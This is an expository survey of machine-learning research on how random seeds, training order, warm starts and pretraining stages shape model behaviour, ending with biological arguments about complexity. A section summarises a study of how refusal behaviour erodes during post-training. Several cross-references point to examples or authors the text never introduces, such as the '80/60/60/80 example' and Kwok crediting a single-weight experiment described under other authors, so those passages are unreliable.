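Comparing final answers ignores how confident each model was. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the full set of probabilities that models give to the next token, using five of the seeds at each PolyPythias size. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s) after the same text, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

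KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the models give identical probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one model gives them 50% and 50% while the other gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in a sample of text, and found four phases.

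| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Every token about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Tokens in proportion to how common they are | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that depend on the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Increasingly settled predictions | Falls slowly in larger models |

In the third phase, the models became less alike even though every model's loss was still falling. To see how this can happen, suppose the next word is "doctor", and two models at first both give it a probability of 1%. Later, both give "doctor" 30%, but one gives "nurse" 60% and the other gives "teacher" 60%. Both have a lower loss than before, but their predictions differ more.

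In the last phase, repeated runs of larger models became similar again faster than those of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models barely did, and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. Untrained networks are close together only because they all give every token roughly the same probability, so the small models may still have learned much in common.

How closely models trained from different seeds agreed also depended on the type of word. They came to agree on common words and on function words, such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended further apart than they had started. Average loss doesn't reveal this because common words make up so much of any text. A user who asks about an obscure subject is more likely to get an answer that depends on the seed.

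Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads, the circuits that continue earlier patterns, may stabilise training, because they form at about the time the final phase begins. The learning rate also stops rising and starts to fall around then, which could stabilise training too. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule may have shaped the early phases. They found similar late phases in a set of BERT models but could not look for the first two phases because the set lacked early checkpoints.

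The results on model size support the view that models with different training histories converge, at least in their average predictions. But the largest model compared had 410 million weights, so applying the trend to today's much larger models is an extrapolation.

### Why one source of chance is enough

A seed usually sets both the starting weights and the data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested whether varying both produces more spread than varying one. They used language models of 300 million weights and trained five models for each condition on 200 million tokens.

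| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

All three standard deviations are tiny compared with the loss, about 3.6. If the two effects were independent and simply added, varying both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured figure is lower, so either effect alone seems to produce most of the spread. But with only five models per condition, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the true value for varying both could still be 0.0105.

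An older study, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020), has far more runs. It fine-tuned a 340-million-weight version of BERT 2,100 times, with only the 2,048 weights of the final layer starting at random. On three of the four tasks, it combined each of 25 sets of starting weights with each of 25 data orders, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two.

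One task, with about 2,500 training examples, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.6 points on average when only the data order varied, 6.7 when only the starting weights varied, and 6.9 overall. The corresponding variances are about 44, 45 and 48. If the two effects simply added, the first two variances would sum to the third, but their sum is nearly twice as large. This implies that roughly 85% of the variation came from particular combinations of data order and starting weights, as in the invented 80/60/60/80 example, or from other randomness such as rounding. Dodge and colleagues ran each combination only once, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

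Part of the reason is that some runs failed, doing little better than always giving the most common answer. Whether a run failed depended heavily on the combination. Some choices were still better than others on average, and one set of starting weights ranked in the top three on all four tasks. Unlike the outliers in PolyPythias, poor fine-tuning runs often showed early signs of trouble, so developers could save computing time by stopping them.

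In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) offer an explanation for why a second source of randomness adds so little. They trained pairs of networks identically except for one weight in the first layer, which they changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The resulting difference in final loss was about 18 million times the size of that change. Changing this single bit produced about as much variation between models as other sources of randomness did.

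They conclude that any change to the weights, however slight, will cause at least this much variation. Once one source has caused this variation, another adds little to it.

### Rounding and exact repeats

Even arithmetic can introduce the first small change. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

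Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most models, divide long sums among many units. Some programs add the partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can change from one run to the next. The order can also change with the software version, the type of chip, or the number of chips. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, so two runs with the same seed can begin to diverge within a few steps.

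To repeat a run exactly, a developer has to fix the starting weights, the order of the training examples and every other random choice, and use programs that always add numbers in the same order. If a run stops partway, the developer also has to restore the complete training state, not just the weights.

Some teams now do this, including the developers of OPEN-1B and DeepSeek-V4. Kim and colleagues made their training runs on TPUs, Google's AI chips, match to the last bit, partly so that an interrupted run could resume without changing the outcome. Van der Wal and colleagues published the shuffled data for each of their seeds. Exact repeats also let experimenters study one change at a time, as Kwok and colleagues did when they altered a single weight.

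### How far benchmark scores vary

Models from repeated runs can have similar losses but widely different test scores. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, two tests of finding information in documents. Scores still varied substantially when every run used the same data order. Loss on ordinary text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending, were relatively stable.

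Researchers often compare two architectures at this scale by training one model of each. Allen-Zhu warns that a 2-point advantage may come from the seed alone. The practice is common elsewhere too. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, cite a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model is better. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that much of the variation in scores between runs of an image classifier comes from the limited number of test images. Each run gets a few different images right by luck, and the runs would score almost the same if tested on unlimited similar images.

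Jordan derives this from two observations. In a given run, an error on one image doesn't make an error on another any more or less likely. The runs are also calibrated as a group, which is easiest to explain with two classes, A and B. If a share q of the runs assign an image to class A, then among all images with the same q, about a share q really belong to A. On such images, a run is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of its result is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. For a test of n images and an average error rate e, the variance of the accuracy is therefore

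e/(2n).

With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation across runs is √(0.1/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The best and worst of eight equally good runs would typically differ by about 2 points. With 10,000 images, the gap would shrink to about 0.6 points.

A follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), tested the claim with 10,000 training runs at each of several settings. The estimated variance in true ability was at most a fifth of the variance in test scores. Jordan's earlier experiments needed long training to reach a level this low, while the new method reached it within 20 passes through the data. The follow-up concludes that how quickly training converges matters more than how long it lasts.

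This kind of luck could explain many of the 1-to-4-point gaps that Allen-Zhu found, but probably not the largest. The variance on a single question is at most ¼, so if errors are independent, the standard deviation on a 1,000-question test is at most 1.6 points, and the scores of eight runs would typically span no more than about 4.5 points. A 9-point gap on a test of that size would suggest that errors were correlated, as they would be if some runs had learned a skill that others lacked. Jordan's results are for image classifiers that had mostly mastered their task, and may not hold for language models that are still learning theirs.

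### Same score, different answers

Even if every run produces an equally good model, it can still matter to a user which one a developer releases, because the models may get different questions right. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If they make errors on the same questions, they are both right on 60% of them. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If their errors never overlap, they are both right on only 20%, because each model gets a different 40% wrong.

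Zhou and colleagues measured where real models fall in this range. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and compared all ten pairs of models for each task. The table covers three of these tasks, each with two possible answers. In COPA, the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event, and in WiC, it judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

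| | COPA | WiC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 73.2% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| Both right, lowest possible | 46.4% | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Both right, if independent | 53.6% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| Both right, measured | 57.0% | 58.0% | 82.4% |
| Same answer, measured | 67.6% | 79.1% | 94.8% |

On BoolQ, the two models mostly got the same questions right and wrong. On COPA, they were both right only slightly more often than independent models would be, and changing the seed changed the answer to about a third of the questions. Accuracy was higher on COPA than on WiC, but agreement was lower, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its answers depend on the seed.

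Runs tended to agree more on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41. The results come from only five seeds and one older model, so they are limited evidence about current systems.

Kim and colleagues found indirect evidence of similar differences between pretrained models. They averaged the predictions of several models with 300 million weights each that differed only in their seeds. Averaging would have changed nothing if the models had made the same predictions, but as the researchers added models, the loss fell from about 3.6 towards an estimated limit of 3.34. That improvement is about 30 times the standard deviation of the loss between runs. Averaging three models gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data.

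These models were trained for 16 passes over the same small dataset, which may have allowed them to differ more than ordinary pretraining does. Averaging the models' weights instead of their predictions gave almost random performance on benchmarks, as expected given the loss barriers between separate runs.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in other conditions. The two clusters of BERT models described earlier are an example.

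Jordan's argument doesn't remove this problem, because it concerns average performance on data like the test set. A larger test of the same kind would only show more precisely that the models score alike. To find out whether they behave differently on other kinds of data, a developer has to train several models and compare them on inputs unlike the training data.

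## Whether the order of training stages leaves a lasting mark

A model's history depends on chance, through the random seed, and also on developers' decisions about what the model should learn first, what it should learn last and how long each stage should take. Many experiments show that an early stage can affect a model long after that stage ends. Few show that the order of the stages is responsible, because most also changed which data the models saw, or how much.

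### Critical periods and warm starts

If something blocks a kitten's eye early in life, that eye may never see properly, even after the obstruction is gone. Biologists call the time when this can happen a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for critical periods in image classifiers. They blurred the photographs in CIFAR-10, much as a cataract would, by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained networks on the blurred photographs and then for 160 passes on the sharp ones, and compared them with a network trained only on the sharp ones for 160 passes. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the finished network made up to three times as many errors as the comparison network.

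In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different times. Networks were most sensitive to it around pass 30, while they were still improving quickly, and a late blur did little or no harm. The kind of deficit also mattered. Upside-down photographs and swapped labels had no lasting effect, and pure noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues reason that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail.

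"Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks" explains the lasting damage from early training on blurred photographs using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a weight. If a weight has Fisher information F and changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is proportional to Fδ². The total over all weights rose quickly at the start of training, then fell while accuracy was still slowly rising. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In a network trained only on sharp photographs, the most important connections were in the middle layers, but training on blurred photographs shifted them to a layer near the output. They moved back only if the network received sharp photographs before the critical period ended. The match in timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove that the fall in Fisher information makes the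 damage permanent.

A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), fed the left and right parts of each photograph into separate pathways and blurred one side at first. Even when the blurring was brief, neurons kept encoding only the side that had been sharp. Gradient starvation could produce this result, because a network that can already answer from one side learns little from the other.

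Early training can harm a network even when the data is sound. Developers often receive new data after training a model, and they can save time by continuing from the old weights, which is called a warm start. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained some networks on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them, and trained others on the full set from random weights.

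| Network and optimizer | Held-out accuracy, fresh start | Held-out accuracy, warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression has no hidden layers and its loss has a single minimum, which probably explains why the warm start barely affected it. The ResNets fitted their training images equally well with or without the warm start, so the problem would not have shown up in the training score. Even a few passes through the half-sized set reduced the final accuracy.

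Ash and Adams point to an imbalance between the gradients from old and new images. A warm-started network is already confident about the old images, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new ones. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. In a simple network with L layers, shrinking the weights multiplies the output scores by λᴸ, which keeps their ranking but makes the network less confident. For example, with three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores shrink to 0.6³ = 0.216 of their previous size. If there are only two labels and the correct one scored 5 higher, the gap shrinks to 1.08 and the correct label's probability falls from 99.3% to 75%. The old images then produce larger gradients again. In a test where new images arrived 1,000 at a time, networks treated this way with λ = 0.6 were as accurate as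 fresh ones and trained much faster.

Some combinations of learning rate and batch size also closed the gap, but training took as long as starting fresh. The more accurate warm-started networks ended with weights that had little correlation with their starting weights, so they seem to have succeeded by losing what they had learned in the first stage. The networks in the table used a learning rate of 0.001. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, plain SGD at that rate also preserved the scale of the starting weights, while Adam largely erased its effect. Yet warm-starting still lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the Adam-trained networks in the table. A training method that removes the effect of the starting weights' scale can therefore still preserve the effects of an earlier stage.

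### When more training makes a model harder to improve

Pretraining is a warm start on different data, and it usually helps. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared language models trained only on Python code with models pretrained on English text and then fine-tuned on Python. For a model with 40 million weights and just 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, pretraining helped as much as adding about a thousand times that much code.

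The benefit shrinks as the supply of code grows. When code was scarce, the amount of extra Python that pretraining was worth followed the formula

D_T = k × D^0.18 × N^0.38,

where D is the number of characters of Python, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. Dividing by D shows that each tenfold increase in the supply of Python reduces the relative benefit by a factor of 10^0.82, or about 6.6.

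Pretraining hurt the smallest models, although by this formula its benefit should shrink but never turn negative. Models of about a million weights did better without pretraining when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a fresh model needed to come within 1% of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that pretraining can act as a bad initialization from which the model struggles to recover. But they did little tuning, and they acknowledge that better settings might solve the problem and that large models might not have it.

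Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining" and attribute it to weights that become more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. The proposed mechanism is almost the opposite of ossification, because the model loses too much of what it knew when it adapts, rather than adapting too little. Kwok and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable fits this mechanism better than it fits ossification.

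In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of object types from ImageNet, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a decline in scores would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, those trained with standard methods did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse. Forgetting doesn't explain the decline, because each test covered only the task the network had just learned.

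In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a network the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, five at a time, and kept training it on the old ones. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 categories the network began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same categories, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The decline was worse in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about the first 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

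Many neurons in these networks had stopped responding, and the rest had become less varied. A common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent cannot revive it. The best remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used neurons. A penalty on large weights often helped too, while the Adam optimizer made the problem worse. This only superficially resembles generative entrenchment, because a dormant neuron is stuck without anything depending on it.

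Language models go through only a handful of training stages rather than thousands of tasks, so they may never reach this point. The robot is a closer parallel to long reinforcement learning on a language model, because in both cases the system's behaviour determines what data it learns from next.

### Order, recency and the amount of data

A clean test of order would train two models on the same data, the same number of times, in different orders. Most of the experiments above don't do this. The blurred networks trained on images that the comparison network never saw. The warm-started networks trained for longer in total and saw half of the images more often than the rest. The ossified models had trained on English text, and the others had not. These studies show that later training may fail to repair the effects of earlier training, but they don't show that reversing the stages would have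 avoided the harm.

The experiment with 40 passes of blur comes closest to isolating the effect of order, because it varied the timing of the deficit and kept its length constant. It also helps to rule out recency, the tendency of a model to reflect whatever it learned last. If recency were responsible, the latest blur would have done the most damage, but it did the least.

In other experiments, researchers can check for recency by giving both models the same further training. In the one-weight example, the two orders left the weights 0.25 apart. If both versions then take ten more steps on the same task, whichever task it is, each step halves the gap, leaving about 0.0002. If the loss had two valleys instead, and the two orders had left the weights on opposite sides of the ridge, the same training would keep them apart.

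It therefore helps to vary the length of the common training. If the gap keeps shrinking as that training gets longer, the cause is probably recency. If it levels off above zero, the order has had a lasting effect.

### The last text before post-training

Developers usually decide whether a language model is ready for its next training stage by testing how it behaves. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether two models that behave alike at that point will also respond alike to further training. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. Each copy then trained on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text:

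- ordinary educational web text
- web text selected with a different quality filter
- discussions of values and of how AI models should behave
- safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text.

After that, all six copies went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then the same preference tuning on 60,000 pairs of answers. The preference data rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, so any loss of refusals was a side effect.

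After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text copies differed by about one point on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The safety-text copy refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the web-text copy 89.5%. To measure the effect of the next stage, Lu and colleagues subtracted each copy's refusal rate after preference tuning from its rate before, and called the difference "refusal erosion". Comparing only final scores would mix this loss with any difference in the starting rates.

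The table gives the erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds. The first column is for a copy that was fine-tuned without the final window of pretraining.

| Test | No final window | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

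The web-text copy therefore ended at about 57% refusals and the safety-text copy at about 64%, even though the safety-text copy had started slightly lower. The other kinds of text gave little or no consistent protection, with the partial exception of synthetic educational text. The discussions of values contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did, so the safety-text copy probably wasn't just repeating phrases it had read.

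To test the effect of order separately from data, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. Both copies then went through the same post-training. The copy trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal over the three tests. The copy trained on it first lost 35.9 points, similar to a model trained only on web text.

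This is an order effect in Page's sense, but it seems to depend on the most recent training. Another 500 million tokens of web text removed most of the benefit of the safety text. The experiment doesn't show how long the advantage of training on the safety text last would persist, because post-training was short compared with pretraining.

The result did not depend on preference tuning. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's by only 6.1. They then repeated the preference-tuning experiment with Pythia-1B, a model from a different family. Refusal rates fell by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. This comparison is harder to interpret because the safety-text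 version started with a refusal rate almost five points lower, but it still ended ten points higher.

The effect nearly vanished when the final window was a tiny share of the data the model had already been trained on. These results come from later checkpoints of the same OLMo model, with the window fixed at 500 million tokens.

| Pretraining before the window | Window as a share of it | Refusal saved by safety text (points) |
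|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2 points implied by the previous table because it includes test questions that overlapped with the safety text. The middle figure varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. Later checkpoints are also more mature, which alone might make them more resistant. Lu and colleagues therefore went back to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened the window. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million, about 0.01% of prior training, had almost none.

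At least one large developer has used a larger share than any in the experiment. Olmo 3's stage of selected material was 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% of the 5.9 trillion that came before it. The effect in the experiment grew with the share, but Olmo 3's material was a mixture and its models were much larger, so the result may not carry over.

Two models that behave alike may respond differently to further training because a refusal rate doesn't show how close each model came to complying. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, and the score is usually 1 in one model and 3 in another. Both usually refuse, but if further training lowers both scores by 2, only the first model stops refusing. Lu and colleagues did not find a mechanism, however. Preference tuning moved the weights of both copies by almost the same proportion, and a probe for an internal signal associated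 with refusal did not clearly separate them.

The claim that the copies matched also calls for some caution, because with three seeds only a fairly large difference would have been statistically significant. The seeds covered fine-tuning, preference tuning and testing but not the final window, so the study doesn't show how much two windows of the same text would vary. The safety-text copy also wasn't clearly safer. It refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general tests, and a separate classifier rated its answers as barely less harmful, if at all.

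Even so, the experiment is a problem for mid-training checks that look only at behaviour, because two checkpoints can pass the same test and still differ in how well that behaviour will survive the next stage.

### Where cognitive biases come from

Fine-tuning teaches refusal on purpose, but models also pick up unintended habits, including versions of human cognitive biases. For instance, a model might prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether such biases come mainly from pretraining, fine-tuning data or chance.

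Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. They trained each model on each set separately, with three seeds per combination. They scored every resulting model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. They then measured how different two models' biases were by the distance between their lists of 32 scores.

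| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models from different pretrained bases were about 12% further apart than models from the same base, while models trained on different instruction data were only about 4% further apart than models trained on the same data. On two biases where the original models leaned in opposite directions, most models kept the direction of their pretrained base after the instruction data was swapped. Pretraining therefore had more influence than the instruction data, but models with the same base still differed a good deal. Individual scores also varied between seeds, sometimes from near zero to much higher.

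OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two. The main experiments also used a method that trains a small set of added weights, which might preserve more of the original model than full fine-tuning would. Itzhak and colleagues partly address both concerns with fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which resemble each other more closely. The fine-tuned versions also grouped by their pretrained base.

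Pretraining involves vastly more text than fine-tuning, and that alone could explain its greater influence. The evidence above therefore doesn't show that pretraining matters more because it comes first.

### The first 500 steps

The amount of data cannot explain the effect of a very short first stage. In "pre-pretraining", a language model trains briefly on artificial sequences before training on ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) mainly used strings of interleaved brackets, such as "( [ ( ] ) )", in which every bracket that opens must later close. This first stage lasted 500 steps, or about a billion tokens. They then reset the optimizer and began normal pretraining, so the first stage could affect the second only through the weights.

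The experiment covered models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, each trained on four mixtures of pretraining text. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, nine of the 12 combinations scored at least 0.6 points higher on an average of ten benchmarks than models that skipped the first stage, which was 500 steps of training on brackets. Control models that spent those 500 steps on ordinary text gained almost nothing, so the benefit came from the brackets, not the extra training.

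The gain did not fade with longer training. For models with 3 billion weights, it was 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens, depending on the text. On one mixture, a model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while a model without that start scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Among models with 7 billion weights, the one that started with brackets was still one point ahead at 75.5 billion tokens.

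These gains are small, and Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most configurations only once. Allen-Zhu found that changing only the random seed can move some benchmark scores by several points, although an average of ten benchmarks should vary less. The best evidence that early data can have a large effect comes from a first stage that trained models to remove duplicates from lists. After this stage, the 3-billion-weight models scored an average of 7.2 points lower during the second half of pretraining and did worse on all four mixtures.

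Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets did not consistently improve models' results on grammar tests, although earlier researchers thought that brackets teach a model something about grammar. The artificial tasks that helped all required the model to find a particular earlier position in a sequence, and models trained on them became better at repeating words from earlier in a text. Removing duplicates, by contrast, requires only detecting whether an item has appeared before.

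This study didn't include a test of brackets later in training, so it doesn't show that they have to come first. Its result does contrast with that of the final-window experiment, in which 500 million tokens of web text undid most of the benefit of the safety text. One possible reason is that ordinary text keeps giving a model practice in looking back at earlier words, but little practice in criticising harmful requests. If so, how long a model retains something it learned early depends on whether it keeps practising it in later training. Consistent with this, the gain from brackets almost disappeared when pretraining contained only code and mathematics.

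## Whether systems with more parts vary more: the biological arguments

Many of the experiments described so far used networks far smaller than today's leading models. If systems with more parts vary more, those experiments could understate how much training history matters in a large model. Biologists have long argued about whether this is true of organisms, and some of their arguments rest on mathematics that applies to anything with parts.

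Whether systems with more parts vary more depends on what "vary" means. Variation is the differences that exist between the members of a group or between the parts of one individual. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) distinguishes it from variability, the tendency to vary. A trait can be variable even in a population whose members all happen to be alike, just as sugar is soluble even while it is dry. Novelty is a new kind of trait, such as the first leg, whereas more or less of an existing trait, such as a longer leg, is variation. Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system depend on one another, so that they change or work together.

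### Why parts drift apart

The biologist McShea and the philosopher Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, compare the parts of organisms to the pickets of a new fence. Pollen stains one picket, a passing animal chips the paint on another, and a third goes mouldy at the bottom. The pickets become more and more different, although nothing is pushing them to differ. According to their zero-force evolutionary law, wherever organisms vary and pass on their variations, their parts will on average become more different unless natural selection or some constraint prevents it. The tendency remains even when something opposes it, just as a fence goes on decaying while its owner repaints it.

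McShea and Brandon use "complexity" to mean only the number of types of part, or how much the parts differ. Differences add to complexity even when they are useless or harmful, but integration between the parts does not. They regard diversity as the same thing one level up, so a population is diverse if its organisms vary, just as an organism is complex if its cells vary.

Suppose two parts start out identical, and at each step a trait of each part changes by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If all the changes are independent, their variances add up. After t steps, the traits X and Y each have a variance of σ²t, so the expected squared difference between them is

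E[(X − Y)²] = σ²t + σ²t = 2σ²t.

If each part moves by either +1 or −1, for example, two parts that start identical are still identical after one step half the time and 2 apart the other half. Once they are 2 apart, the next step is as likely to bring them together as to separate them further. But the squared difference goes from 4 to 0, 4, 4 or 16 with equal probability, an average of 6, so it still rises by 2 on average. *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* (McShea, Wang and Brandon, 2019) uses random walks like this one to calculate how likely complexity is to increase over a given time. Biologists can then separate the change the law predicts from the remainder, which they attribute to selection and constraint.

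The formula depends on time but not on the number of parts, so a typical pair of parts differs by the same amount in a system of two parts as in one of 200, although the most different pair will probably differ more in the larger system. The law is therefore a reason to expect differences to grow over time, but only a weak reason to expect larger systems to vary more.

A pull towards a common value can also stop the expected squared difference from growing indefinitely. If each part also moves 10% of the way back towards that value at every step, the expected squared difference levels off at about 10.5σ². Training pulls a network's weights in a similar way, but only in directions that affect the loss.

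### New traits from old components

Random drift can make parts different without making them useful. *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) tries to explain how random genetic changes produce useful new traits. It proposes that since the Cambrian period, which began more than 500 million years ago, animals have built new traits mostly by combining old components in new ways. About 79% of mouse genes have sequences shared with bacteria, other non-animal organisms, or distantly related animals. Humans and sea anemones both have roughly 20,000 to 25,000 genes, so the number of genes can't explain the difference in their complexity.

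The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of components. If each component can be either on or off, 10 components have 1,024 combinations and 20 have about a million. Most combinations might be useless, however, so these numbers are only an upper limit on how many evolution can use.

Gerhart and Kirschner argue that weak linkage, one of the mechanisms that Erden and Faltings want to copy in AI, makes more of the combinations workable. A signal in the body often carries few instructions. The process it triggers can already produce the whole response but normally inhibits itself, and the signal only lifts the inhibition. A new signal can therefore trigger an old process without the process having to change to match.

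Wagner and Altenberg describe a case in which activating one gene was enough to start the development of an entire organ. Biologists activated the gene, called *eyeless*, in the wrong places in fruit flies, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The eyes had corneas, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and they responded electrically to light.

This is a better argument than drift for thinking that systems with more parts can produce more novelty, but it holds only if the links between components are loose and the components themselves stay much the same. Gerhart and Kirschner accept that most changes to the working parts of conserved genes are lethal. Variety in whole animals thus depends on their basic components varying very little.

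### Why random changes help complex organisms less often

The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher gave a geometric argument in 1930 for the opposite conclusion. Treat an organism's n traits as coordinates, so that the organism is a point in n-dimensional space and the best combination of traits is another point at a distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the best point, the new squared distance is

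z² + r² − 2zr cos θ.

The mutation brings the organism closer only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. When there are many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the best point. The average of cos θ is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√n, so values above r/2z become rarer as n grows. For large n, cos θ closely follows a bell curve, and the probability that a mutation helps is approximately

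P = 1 − Φ(r√n/2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than x. If each mutation covers a fifth of the distance to the best point, r/2z is 0.1, and the probabilities are:

| Number of traits (n) | r√n/2z | Probability that a mutation helps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.02 |

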